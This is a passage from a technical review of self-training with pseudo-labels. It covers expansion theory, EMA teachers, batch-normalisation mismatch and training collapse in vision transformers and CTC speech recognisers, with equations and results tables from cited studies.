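Arazo and colleagues report a more extreme case. Their loss included one penalty for uncertain predictions and another, the class-balance penalty, for favouring some classes over others. With 500 labels and a weak class-balance penalty, increasing the weight of the uncertainty penalty from 0.1 to 2 raised the error from 22.9% to 84.0%, close to the 90% error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. When both penalties had a weight of 2, the error was 23.4%, so encouraging confidence did severe damage only when the class-balance penalty was weak.

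### When correct neighbours outnumber the errors

Self-training often improves a network, so it can also reduce errors. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that it does so under certain conditions. They study a classifier that fits fixed pseudo-labels while giving the same answer for altered copies of an image, much as FixMatch tries to do.

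Two images are neighbours if their sets of slightly altered copies overlap. The main condition, called expansion, is that every small set of images within a class has many neighbours in that class. Formally, class $i$ satisfies $(a, c)$-expansion if every set $V$ with $P_i(V) \le a$ also satisfies

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the neighbourhood of $V$, including $V$ itself. Suppose 5% of a class has wrong pseudo-labels and $c = 4$. The neighbourhood of those images covers at least 20% of the class, so it includes at least 15% with correct labels. A classifier that gives neighbours the same answer can match more pseudo-labels by correcting the 5% than by spreading the error to the 15%.

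The second condition is separation: altering an image should almost never move it into another class. Let $\mu$ be the largest share of images for which this can happen. The theorem also requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, and that the expansion factor is above 3. If $\bar{a}$ is the highest error rate in any class and $\bar{c}$ is the expansion factor, the best classifier under Wei and colleagues' objective satisfies

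$$\text{Err}(\hat{G}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{pl}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu, \qquad c = \min\{1/\bar{a},\, \bar{c}\}$$

If the original pseudo-labeller $G_{pl}$ mislabels 10% of every class and $\bar{c} = 6$, the new classifier $\hat{G}$ has an error of at most 4% plus $2.4\mu$. As the worst class's error rate approaches one third, the factor $2/(c-1)$ that multiplies the pseudo-labeller's error approaches 1, and the guaranteed improvement shrinks to zero.

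A good average accuracy is therefore not enough to meet the condition. The two-class example fails it because 60% of the B images have the wrong label. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs fail it by a wide margin, since even the classes that started at 60% accuracy had too many errors. Some of those classes still improved to 80%, so self-training can improve a class even when the condition isn't met.

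The theorem has other limits as a guide to collapse. It describes the best solution to an objective, which gradual training may not reach. It also assumes one fixed set of pseudo-labels, whereas FixMatch's can change at every step. Wei and colleagues extend their results to deep networks and finite datasets, but expansion is hard to check because it concerns every possible image from a class, not just those in the training set. Their evidence for expansion comes from generated images.

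### Many small updates and unequal classes

*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2026) analyses repeated relabelling in a much simpler setting. The data form two round clouds of points, one per class, and a linear classifier separates them. Only the first classifier trains on true labels. In each later round, the current classifier labels a fresh batch of points, and a new classifier trains on those labels with a penalty on large weights.

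Takahashi finds that with few rounds, making large updates and training only on confident labels works best. With many rounds, using predicted probabilities as labels and keeping the penalty small works better, because each round then changes the classifier only slightly. The useful part of each update is proportional to the penalty, while the noise is proportional to the penalty squared, so with a small enough penalty the useful changes add up almost without noise.

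Let $M$ be the squared cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the ideal one, so that $M = 1$ is perfect alignment. For very small updates, Takahashi derives

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = C_t\,M(1 - M)$$

If $C_t$ stays positive, $M$ approaches 1 from any starting value above 0. Self-training can therefore find the right direction even from a weak first classifier, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. When the two classes were equally common, many rounds of self-training performed almost as well as supervised training on the same amount of data. However, performance was catastrophically poor when the batches were too small relative to the number of input dimensions.

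Unequal classes caused a different failure. A linear classifier also has an offset, a constant that favours one class for every input. For the squared loss, Takahashi finds

$$m_t = m_0 e^{-t/T}, \qquad b_t = b_0 + (2\rho - 1)\,m_0\big(1 - e^{-t/T}\big)$$

Here $m_t$ is the strength of the weights along the useful direction, $b_t$ is the offset, $\rho$ is the share of one class and $T$ is a time constant. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero but leaves the offset in place. The offset eventually dominates, so the classifier gives nearly every point the same label, even though the direction of its weights is almost perfect. Takahashi restored nearly all of the lost performance by fixing the offset at its initial value and gradually making the labels harder, which supports this explanation.

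The result resembles the $\ln 3$ shift in the two-class example, except that Takahashi's classes are unequal from the start, while in that example the pseudo-labels create the imbalance. Unlike FixMatch, Takahashi's setting uses new data in each round and trains until the loss reaches its minimum. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which includes a step that mathematicians have not made rigorous, but its predictions agreed well with simulations.

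### Denoising against signal forgetting

Repeated self-training can also lose useful information without reinforcing any particular mistake. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows this for linear regression with more input variables than training examples. The first model learns from noisy true values, and each later model learns only from its predecessor's predictions on fresh data.

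In their simplest case, one direction in the data carries all the signal. The prediction error after $t$ rounds is $R_t = F_t + V_t$, where

$$F_t = r^2 s\left(1 - \Big(\frac{s}{s+g}\Big)^{t+1}\right)^2, \qquad V_t = \frac{V_{t-1}}{1+g} + g\,r^2\frac{s^{2t+1}}{(s+g)^{2(t+1)}}$$

$F_t$ measures the loss of signal and $V_t$ the remaining noise. The size of the signal is $r^2$. The data has variance $s$ along the useful direction and 1 in every other direction. With $p$ inputs and $n$ examples per round, $g = p/n - 1$. The noise starts at $V_0 = \sigma^2/g + g s r^2/(s+g)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the original labels.

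With the invented values $s = 25$ and $g = r^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, each round halves the inherited noise but removes only one twenty-sixth of the signal. The error falls from 1.07 to 0.69 after one round and 0.62 after two. It then rises to 0.71 after three rounds, 0.91 after four, and about 3.1 after ten. If training continued forever, the error would approach 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

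Weak signals disappear sooner. With $g = 1$, a direction with $s = 1$ loses half its signal every round, and the noise fades at the same rate. This resembles the loss of weak classes in FixMatch, but here the mechanism is different because the signal fades towards zero and never turns into a confident wrong answer. It also differs from catastrophic forgetting, since there are no pre-trained features to lose.

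Wu and colleagues found a similar U-shaped error curve when they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a moderate amount of noise in the initial labels. With more noise, the improvement lasted longer, as their theory predicts. This suggests the pattern extends to deep networks, but the error curves alone don't establish whether signal forgetting or confirmation bias caused the late rise.

The theory leaves out reused data, confidence thresholds and true labels after the first round, all of which FixMatch uses. Like Takahashi's analysis, it also assumes fixed features. Wu and colleagues leave open whether features that change during training would preserve the signal or make it disappear faster. This matters when comparing starting points because a network trained from scratch must build its features partly from its own labels, while a pre-trained network starts with useful features that those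 labels may damage.

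## Why does accuracy swing or drop suddenly instead of settling?

In Chen and colleagues' pre-trained run, bias towards the stronger classes built up over thousands of steps, but a sudden drop can happen within a few. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that answered 74.4% of chemistry questions correctly at training step 187 and almost none at step 189. Slowly growing errors can make a network vulnerable to such a drop, but a faster process must trigger it. The most likely trigger is the feedback loop created when a network trains on its own labels, which is most direct when the teacher and the student are the same network.

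### How one update can change many labels

When people supply the labels, the loss for a given set of weights stays the same throughout training, so small enough updates bring it down and the network settles. In FixMatch the labels depend on the weights as well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta_t;\ \hat{y}(\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the vector of weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\hat{y}(\theta_t)$ are the pseudo-labels those weights produce. The gradient treats the pseudo-labels as fixed, so it leaves out how the update changes them. The loss can fall at every step while the pseudo-labels drift away from the true labels.

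The confidence threshold can turn a small drift into a large change, because an image gets full weight as soon as it crosses the threshold and none before that. With two classes, a threshold of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. If an update raises the log-odds of class A by 0.3, every image with a probability of A between about 0.93 and 0.95 crosses the threshold at once. If 150 images in a batch already passed as A and another 45 were in that range, the number of A labels rises by 30%, and training on the new labels moves the network further towards A.

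A high confidence threshold makes accepted labels less likely to flip. At a threshold of 0.95, the log-odds of an image accepted as class A must fall by 5.9 before it is accepted as class B. At 0.7 they need to fall by only 1.7, and with no threshold, any update can flip the label of an image near the class boundary. This is consistent with the complete failure Chen and colleagues reported on Food-101 at a threshold of 0.7, although the many wrong labels at that threshold could also explain it.

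*LoopRPT* (2026) proves a related result for a language model that uses a threshold to decide when to stop computing. The decision stays the same if the weights move by less than the margin (the distance from the threshold) divided by the output's sensitivity to the weights. By the same logic, many pseudo-labels should change at once only when the update is large or many images have small margins.

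Whether a shift then dies out depends on how strongly it feeds back. Suppose the labels lean towards A by a small amount $e$, and training on them makes the next labels lean by $ge$. If the gain $g$ is below 1, the lean fades. If $g$ is 1.1, the lean doubles about every seven steps. True labels lower the gain, and having many images just below the threshold raises it. A network could therefore train stably for a long time, become unstable when enough images gather near the threshold, and stabilise again once few remain there.

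This account follows from the loss function but has not been tested directly. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) tracks the share of predictions that FixMatch uses as pseudo-labels during training, but not how many images enter and leave the pseudo-labeled set between two updates.

### Why training keeps moving between solutions

A network can also keep moving because many different solutions fit the unlabelled images about equally well. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018), in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, studied this with a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's predictions for two altered copies of an image:

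$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = \lVert f(x'; w_f) - g(x''; w_g) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the student, with weights $w_f$, and $g$ is the teacher, with weights $w_g$. Athiwaratkun and colleagues used the Π model, in which the student is its own teacher, and Mean Teacher, in which the teacher's weights are an EMA of the student's. Both methods use the teacher's predicted probabilities as targets, with no confidence threshold.

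One study trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 180 epochs with 4,000 labels. The gradient of the consistency loss stayed large until the end and outweighed the gradient from the true labels. Between epochs 170 and 180, the weights moved much further than in supervised training. Over the same epochs, the predicted class changed for 7.1% of test images with the Π model and 6.1% with Mean Teacher, compared with 3.9% in supervised training.

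Athiwaratkun and colleagues argue that the consistency loss makes the network's output less sensitive to small changes in the weights. This creates a wide, flat region in which many sets of weights have a similar loss, and the weights keep moving around its edge during training. Averaging the weights from different points in training should give a network nearer the centre. When they averaged random pairs of networks from late in training, the resulting network's error was about 1.2 points lower than the pair's mean error.

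Averaging many checkpoints also helped. At epoch 180, it cut the Π model's error from 12.6% to 11.9% and Mean Teacher's from 11.4% to 10.7%. By epoch 1,200, the averaged networks' errors had fallen to 10.1% and 9.1%, partly because they had trained for longer. When Athiwaratkun and colleagues abruptly raised the learning rate after epoch 180, the individual networks became less accurate, while the averaged network kept improving.

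These averaged weights never produced any labels, so they gave a better final network without making training more stable. The results are also better evidence that predictions change than that accuracy drops suddenly, because two networks can disagree on 7% of images and still have the same accuracy. In addition, 400 labels per class is a much easier setting than the four per class with which Chen and colleagues saw large swings.

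### What an EMA teacher averages over

An EMA teacher puts the average inside the loop by using it to produce the labels. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, updated the teacher's weights $\theta'$ after every step:

$$\theta'_t = m\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t$$

The momentum $m$ is a number slightly below 1. Substituting the formula into itself shows how much each past version of the student counts:

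$$\theta'_t = (1-m)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} m^k\,\theta_{t-k} + m^t\,\theta'_0$$

The student from $k$ steps ago has weight $(1-m)m^k$, so in a long run the average age is

$$(1-m)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,m^k = \frac{m}{1-m}$$

This is 999 steps for a momentum of 0.999 and 9,999 steps for 0.9999. The cut-off is gradual. With a momentum of 0.999, the latest 1,000 versions of the student make up 63% of the teacher. The table shows how this affects a disturbance that moves the student away for 50 steps, and how much of the starting weights is left after 500 steps.

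| Momentum | Average age in steps | Share of a 50-step disturbance that reaches the teacher | Share of starting weights left after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 99.5% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 4.9% | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.5% | 95% |

A brief disturbance therefore barely changes the labels at a momentum of 0.999, and the student can return to its earlier state. A lasting error does get through. If the student immediately leans $g$ times as far as the teacher's labels, the teacher's own lean changes by

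$$e_{t+1} = m\,e_t + (1-m)\,g\,e_t = \big[1 + (1-m)(g-1)\big]\,e_t$$

With $g = 1.1$ and no delay, the error doubles in about seven steps. With a momentum of 0.999, it doubles in about 6,900 steps. But the bracketed factor exceeds 1 whenever $g$ does, whatever the momentum, so the delay alone changes only how fast the error grows.

Averaging can also lower the gain, because an averaged network usually produces more accurate labels. Athiwaratkun and colleagues compared two uses of the average on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels. The Π model had an error of 21.9%, and an EMA of its weights, used only for evaluation, had 21.7%. The error fell to 18.8% when the EMA also served as the teacher, so most of the benefit came from better labels during training.

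### What the delay does not remove

*Dual Student* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that an EMA teacher loses its independence from the student as training converges. If the student's weights converge, the teacher's converge to the same values. In the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, the distance between teacher and student shrank towards zero, whereas two separately trained networks stayed apart. On one misclassified image, the student with an EMA teacher never corrected its prediction because the teacher had picked up the same mistake, while a student that exchanged labels with a second network corrected it quickly.

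*Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) provides similar evidence. In its experiment, a separate network supplied the pseudo-labels for the first 25,000 steps. When an EMA teacher then replaced it completely, accuracy fell steadily from 43.3. When the two labellers alternated instead, accuracy reached 47.3. A slow loop with a gain above 1 would produce such a steady decline, which can continue for a long time in a deployed model.

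The best momentum keeps the teacher steady without slowing its improvement too much. *Unbiased Teacher for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) tested values from 0.5 to 0.9999. Accuracy was highest at 0.99. It was lower and more variable at 0.5, and steadiest at 0.9999, but at that value the teacher improved too slowly. Tarvainen and Valpola also found that performance dropped quickly outside a fairly narrow range.

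Guo and colleagues measured the effect of delay more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained language model, to match a teacher copied from itself and varying how often they refreshed the copy. The teacher also saw a successful answer to the question where one was available, so true answers influenced training.

When Guo and colleagues replaced the teacher with a new copy of the model at every step, the model's answers grew to more than 8,000 tokens (word pieces) by step 10, and they stopped the run soon afterwards. When they replaced it every two steps, training broke down around step 87 and accuracy ended at 22.5%. Replacing it every 50 steps gave 75.5% accuracy after 100 steps, compared with 71.3% for an EMA teacher of about the same average age and 69.7% for a teacher that never changed. Accuracy didn't rise smoothly with the interval, so gaps of a few points may be noise, but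 the failures at one and two steps are too large to be noise.

Copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps also caused the sudden drop at step 189. In that longer run, the refresh at step 150 happened while the student was unusually uncertain, and Guo and colleagues argue that it locked a temporary disturbance into the teacher. The chemistry run and a similar one on biology questions collapsed with all three random seeds. The EMA teacher avoided the sudden collapse, but its student's outputs became steadily more random and its accuracy fell gradually from a peak of 79.8% to 71.3%.

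### When the teacher's batch statistics don't fit its weights

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance, so that each layer receives inputs of a similar size. During training it computes both from the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends slightly on the other images in the batch.

Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* that this causes trouble for an EMA teacher. The teacher's weights are an average over many past steps, but its means and variances come from the current batch, and the weights did not develop alongside them. Ordinary FixMatch avoids this mismatch because it passes the weakly and strongly altered images through one network together.

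Their remedy, EMAN, also averages the statistics. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the student's running mean and variance, the teacher uses

$$\mu' \leftarrow m\mu' + (1-m)\mu, \qquad \sigma'^2 \leftarrow m\sigma'^2 + (1-m)\sigma^2$$

Cai and colleagues tested this with FixMatch on ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 from scratch with 10% of the labels.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | Statistics used for the pseudo-labels | Accuracy |
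|---|---|---|
| Student itself | Current batch, shared with the student | 67.1% |
| EMA teacher | Current batch | 58.9% |
| EMA teacher | EMAN, momentum 0.999 | 69.2% |
| EMA teacher | EMAN, momentum 0.99999 | 54.6% |
| EMA teacher | Running average of the teacher's own statistics | 61.4% |
| EMA teacher | Running average copied from the student | 68.6% |

Adding an EMA teacher with ordinary batch normalisation to FixMatch lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, but changing only the teacher's normalisation statistics raised it to 2.1 points above plain FixMatch. The training curves finish in the same order. Averaging the weights was clearly not the problem, because when Cai and colleagues averaged plain FixMatch's weights and statistics for evaluation only, the averaged model's accuracy was higher and steadier than the unaveraged model's, especially early in training.

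The poor result at a momentum of 0.99999 supports the mismatch explanation, since the statistics then lag far behind the weights. It is harder to explain why the teacher's own running average recovered only 2.5 of the lost points, since it comes from the teacher's own weights and doesn't depend on the current batch alone. One possible reason is that the student and teacher see differently altered images, which have different statistics. These are steady losses of accuracy, so they show that a mismatch disturbs training, but not that it causes sudden drops.

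### How much the starting weights matter

Immediate feedback destabilises pre-trained networks as well as those trained from scratch, so it can't alone explain why only some of them recover. The failures Guo and colleagues reported began from a pre-trained model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned a language model in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, and training diverged when the student was its own teacher. A frozen teacher was stable but limited, and an EMA teacher did best. In all three cases, however, the teacher also saw expert demonstrations.

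The starting weights do change what a slow teacher retains. Early in training from scratch, an EMA teacher still contains much of a random network. Tarvainen and Valpola therefore used a momentum of 0.99 at first and 0.999 later, so that the teacher would quickly discard the inaccurate early weights. With a pre-trained network, keeping the starting weights can be useful. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), which fine-tuned an image generator for 500 steps, a momentum of 0.9 produced visible artefacts and scores below the original model's, while 0.999 worked best. According to the table above, the starting weights still made up 61% of the teacher at the end of the 0.999 run.

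Run length matters for the same reason. A momentum of 0.9999 averages over about 10,000 steps, which is 1% of a million-step run from scratch but 25% of a 40,000-step fine-tuning run. A teacher that slow would stay close to the pre-trained weights for much of the fine-tuning run, which protects against errors but also limits improvement. Freezing the teacher can work better than updating it. When *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) adapted a trained detector to new images without labels, a frozen teacher scored 46.2 and one updated at every step scored 44.0.

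With 10% of the ImageNet labels, EMAN improved on plain FixMatch by about as much from scratch (2.1 points) as after self-supervised pre-training with MoCo (1.8 points). With 1% of the labels, the gain after pre-training was 6.9 points. Cai and colleagues didn't test ordinary batch normalisation in an EMA teacher after pre-training, so the harm from the mismatch could still differ between the two starting points. Networks that normalise each example separately, as most transformers do, avoid the mismatch in both cases.

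Batch size may matter more than any of this. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) used a pre-trained network to label every pixel of an image, with confidence thresholds that adapted during training. With four images per batch, the student's accuracy peaked within five epochs and then fell more steeply than with 16. The paper treats these runs only as an indication, because a compute deadline cut them short. But they fit the idea that a noisy update does more damage when fewer images contribute to it. Chen and colleagues' pre-trained runs also used much smaller batches than their runs from scratch.

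## When does training from scratch fail outright?

Networks trained from scratch don't always recover from a drop in performance. Without self-supervised pre-training, vision transformers on ImageNet and speech recognisers with ten hours of transcribed audio have both collapsed completely during self-training. In both cases, researchers prevented the collapse by changing how the method produced pseudo-labels, without adding pre-training.

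### Vision transformers on ImageNet

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns from data how they relate. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has more structure built in, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers therefore usually need more training data.

*Semi-supervised Vision Transformers at Scale* (Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2022) compared FixMatch to an EMA teacher on two of these networks, ViT-Small (22 million weights) and ViT-Base (86 million). Some runs started from scratch, and the others started from a masked autoencoder (MAE), a network that had learned without labels to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs. Results are accuracies in per cent.

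| Network | Pre-training | Share of ImageNet labels | Labels only | FixMatch | EMA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | None | 10% | not given | close to 0 | 65.6 |
| ViT-Base | None | 10% | not given | close to 0 | 68.9 |
| ViT-Base | MAE | 10% | 73.7 | 74.8 | 78.1 |
| ViT-Base | MAE | 1% | 57.4 | close to 0 | 65.3 |

Before using pseudo-labels, the runs without pre-training trained for 500 epochs on the labelled 10% of ImageNet, about 128 photographs per class. The first pseudo-labels should therefore have been far better than random, and FixMatch must have destroyed accuracy that the networks already had.

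In the last row, the pre-trained ViT-Base had 1% of the labels, or about 13 labelled photographs per class. It scored 57.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and FixMatch then reduced that score almost to zero. Pre-training prevented the collapse with 10% of the labels, but FixMatch still added only 1.1 points to the labels-only score, compared with 4.4 for the EMA teacher.

Cai and colleagues suggest that FixMatch collapses because its teacher and student are the same network. The EMA teacher's success in all three cases where FixMatch failed supports this. But sharing a network can't be the whole cause, because plain FixMatch worked on a ResNet-50 trained from scratch in their EMAN experiments, though starting from MoCo features added 3.1 points. The architecture probably explains why FixMatch worked there and failed in the other runs, although the training schedules also differed.

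The failures in the table come from one labelled subset and one random seed. They are unlikely to be flukes, since Cai and colleagues write that FixMatch often failed without pre-training, and they searched confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. However, they cite another group whose vision transformer scored about 10 points below a convolutional network with FixMatch, which is poor but not a collapse. Cai and colleagues give no accuracy curves for the failed runs, so it isn't clear whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually.

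With an EMA teacher, the networks without pre-training gave very consistent results, with a standard deviation below 0.1 points over three labelled subsets and seeds. Cai and colleagues improved ViT-Base from 68.9% to 73.5% by blending pairs of unlabelled images, giving more weight to the image with the more confident pseudo-label.

### How a speech recogniser labels recordings

The speech networks discussed here divide a recording into short frames. For each frame, they predict a probability for every letter and for a "blank", which means no letter. A rule called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) turns the frames into text by merging repeated letters and then removing the blanks. With blanks written as underscores, "hh_e_ll_l_oo" becomes "hello".

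Many frame sequences produce the same text, so the probability of a transcript $y$ for a recording $x$ is a sum over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a \to y}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid x)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of $T$ frame symbols that reduces to $y$, and $p_t$ is the network's prediction for frame $t$. Training raises this probability for the given transcript. To make a pseudo-label, the network takes the most likely symbol in each frame and applies the CTC rule.

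The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the true transcript. A lower WER is better. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, because every word counts as deleted.

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *SlimIPL*, introduced a method that stores pseudo-labels in a cache and reuses them. It trains a network from scratch as follows:

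1. Warm up on the transcribed recordings alone for $M$ updates.
2. Fill the cache with $C$ batches of untranscribed recordings and their pseudo-labels, while continuing to train on the true transcripts.
3. Alternate between updates on true transcripts and updates on batches drawn at random from the cache.
4. Each time a batch is drawn, replace it in the cache with probability $p$. The current network labels the new recordings, and a batch that stays keeps its old labels.

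At each pseudo-labelled update, a given batch leaves the cache with probability $p/C$, so the average age of the labels is about $C/p$ updates. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.1$, that is 10,000 updates. With $C = 100$ and the same $p$, it is 1,000, about the average age of the weights in an EMA teacher with a momentum of 0.999. The cache therefore delays feedback much as an EMA teacher does, but without a second network.

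### Collapse to empty transcriptions

Likhomanenko and colleagues tested the cache on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobook recordings. With ten hours of transcripts and new pseudo-labels at every update, training diverged and the pseudo-labels became empty. Either a cache (11.4% WER) or an EMA teacher (13.0% WER) prevented this. With 100 hours of transcripts, the network reached a WER of 3.9% without a cache and 3.6% with one.

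Networks diverged unpredictably and occasionally recovered. The speech results therefore give some evidence that training from scratch can repair a collapse, but not that it does so reliably.

The CTC formula helps to explain why an empty transcript is such a stable mistake. Only one frame sequence produces it, the one in which every frame is blank, so the loss is

$$-\ln p(\text{empty} \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t(\text{blank} \mid x)$$

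If the blank has a probability of 0.9 in each of 100 frames, the loss on an empty pseudo-label is about 10.5, and the update raises the blank's probability in every frame. Once those probabilities reach 1, that loss is zero, and only the true transcripts can correct the network. The equivalent failure in image classification is giving every image the same label.

Silent recordings can make training unstable. Likhomanenko and colleagues used untranscribed telephone calls, some of which contained only silence. Training slowly diverged towards the end as the network produced more and more empty labels. Removing the recordings with empty transcriptions fixed the problem.

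Whether training fails also depends on the form of the labels. In *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues (2022) trained on the network's full probabilities for each frame instead of a finished transcript. With a cache of 100 batches, training was stable on transcripts but diverged on the probabilities, and the model eventually predicted a blank for every frame. A cache of 1,000 batches stabilized training on the probabilities when there were 100 hours of true transcripts. With ten hours, training on the probabilities alone failed even with caches of 1,000 to 3,000 batches.

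Likhomanenko and colleagues suggest that the CTC loss on a transcript keeps the frames consistent with each other, while separate targets for each frame don't. In their measurements, the most likely symbols in individual frames changed erratically between updates but the resulting transcripts changed smoothly, which fits this explanation. Training was stable when a fixed teacher supplied the probabilities, so constant relabelling was also part of the cause. Penalties that kept the blank symbol from dominating only delayed the divergence.

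### Starting without a labelled warm-up

Berrebbi and colleagues removed the warm-up, so the network labelled recordings while its output was still mostly random, and the first pseudo-labels had a WER above 90%. Whether training failed depended on what happened to a batch after the network had used it.

| Treatment of a used batch | WER with 10 hours of transcripts | WER with 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
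| Always replaced | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| Replaced 10% of the time, otherwise kept with its old labels | diverged | diverged |
| Replaced 10% of the time, otherwise kept with new labels | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| As in the row above, but always replaced after 130,000 steps | 13.7% | 4.8% |

The second row is the original slimIPL setting. With a cache of 1,000 batches, near-random labels stay in use for about 10,000 pseudo-labelled updates on average. This delay protects a reasonably good network from a brief disturbance, but it does harm at the very start of training because the network keeps learning from its worst labels. Refreshing the labels of the batches that stayed in the cache was enough to prevent the divergence.

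Berrebbi and colleagues also changed how the network chose its labels. Instead of taking the most likely symbol in each frame, they sampled one with probability

$$q_t(w) = \frac{p_t(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w'} p_t(w')^{1/\tau}}$$

where $w$ is a letter or the blank. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the sample follows the network's own probabilities, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 it becomes the most likely symbol. Suppose again that the blank has a probability of 0.9 in each of 100 frames. Choosing the most likely symbols always gives an empty transcript. Sampling at $\tau = 1$ gives about ten non-blank frames on average, and the chance of an empty transcript is only about 0.003%.

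The sampled labels are noisier, so Berrebbi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.1 during training. They ran each temperature setting 12 times, with two amounts of transcribed speech, two cache schedules and three random seeds.

| Temperature | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|
| 0 (most likely symbol) | 3 of 12 |
| 0.1 throughout | 3 of 12 |
| 1 throughout | 0 of 12 |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.1 | 0 of 12 |

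Twelve runs per setting is a small number, but the pattern is fairly convincing because no run diverged in either of the two settings that began at a temperature of 1. However, with ten hours of transcripts and one of the cache schedules, keeping the temperature at 1 raised the WER on the harder test recordings from 21.4% to 31.2%, while lowering the temperature gradually reduced the WER to 20.1%.

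Sampling alone did not prevent collapse when Berrebbi and colleagues used five pseudo-labelled updates for every update on true transcripts. Training succeeded only when they also set each cached batch's probability of being replaced to the share of its labels that had changed since it entered the cache.

### When a longer warm-up helps and when it hurts

A warm-up should improve the first pseudo-labels, but two groups found opposite effects from making it longer. Both used slimIPL with ten hours of transcribed audiobooks. The starting WER in the table was measured on harder recordings than the final WERs were.

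| Warm-up updates | Likhomanenko and colleagues: WER when pseudo-labelling began | Likhomanenko and colleagues: final WER | Berrebbi and colleagues: final WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91% | 54.3% | not tested |
| 10,000 | 73% | 23.7% | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 11.4% | 17.1% |
| 40,000 | 55% | 10.7% | 22.9% |

Berrebbi and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting, meaning that the network learned the ten hours of transcripts too closely and carried the resulting errors into its pseudo-labels. This is plausible, but they don't report the training error that would show it. When they trained slimIPL with ten hours of transcripts for their final comparisons, they used a warm-up of 20,000 to 50,000 updates, so they can't have found that a shorter warm-up was always better.

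The two groups used different recordings, batch sizes and ways of encoding a frame's position, any of which could explain the disagreement. Likhomanenko and colleagues' ten-hour set had 24 speakers, while Berrebbi and colleagues' had about 250. With 100 hours of transcripts, warm-up length hardly mattered. Likhomanenko and colleagues got a WER between 3.6% and 3.9% with warm-ups of 5,000 to 50,000 updates.

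A long warm-up is a poor substitute for broad self-supervised pre-training because it repeats the same small labelled set. Once the network fits that set, the true labels do little to correct the pseudo-labels. The network may still make confident mistakes on unfamiliar voices.

Self-supervised pre-training uses far more varied data. Berrebbi and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a speech network pre-trained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech audio without transcripts, on their ten transcribed hours. It reached a WER of 7.4% without any pseudo-labels. A network trained from random weights on the same ten hours reached 28.2%. The two architectures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that broad pre-training would produce much better first labels for self-training.

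Self-training from scratch can nearly match fine-tuning a pre-trained model when it stays stable. Berrebbi and colleagues' network reached a word error rate of 8.2% with the same ten hours of transcripts, using sampled labels, a cache that adapted to label changes and no warm-up.

### What the first pseudo-labels must be like

Training from scratch can succeed even when the first pseudo-labels are mostly wrong. With 100 hours of transcribed speech, Likhomanenko and colleagues started pseudo-labelling at a word error rate of 80% and finished at 3.9%, the same as when they started at 23%. With ten hours, they started slightly better, at 73%, but finished at 23.7%. The amount of transcribed speech available to correct the mistakes therefore mattered more than the quality of the first labels.

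A WER of 80% also overstates the errors in speech labels, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. In one of Berrebbi and colleagues' results, 10.1% of letters were wrong but the WER was 25.4%. The network can learn which sounds go with which letters even from a transcript with very few correct words.

The labels have to depend on what is in the recording. If a network gives every recording the same transcript, its labels carry no information about the sounds, however long it trains. The network also has to replace its early labels as it improves, which is why refreshing the cache helped so much.

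In *Unified Speech Recognition*, Haliassos, Mira and colleagues (2024) trained one network to transcribe speech from sound, lip movements or both. They started with a randomly initialised EMA teacher and 30 hours of transcribed video. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the network used few pseudo-labels at first and steadily more as the teacher improved, as in FixMatch. Training also gave competitive results with no threshold. Self-training can therefore start from random weights without filtering if it has an EMA teacher and enough true labels.

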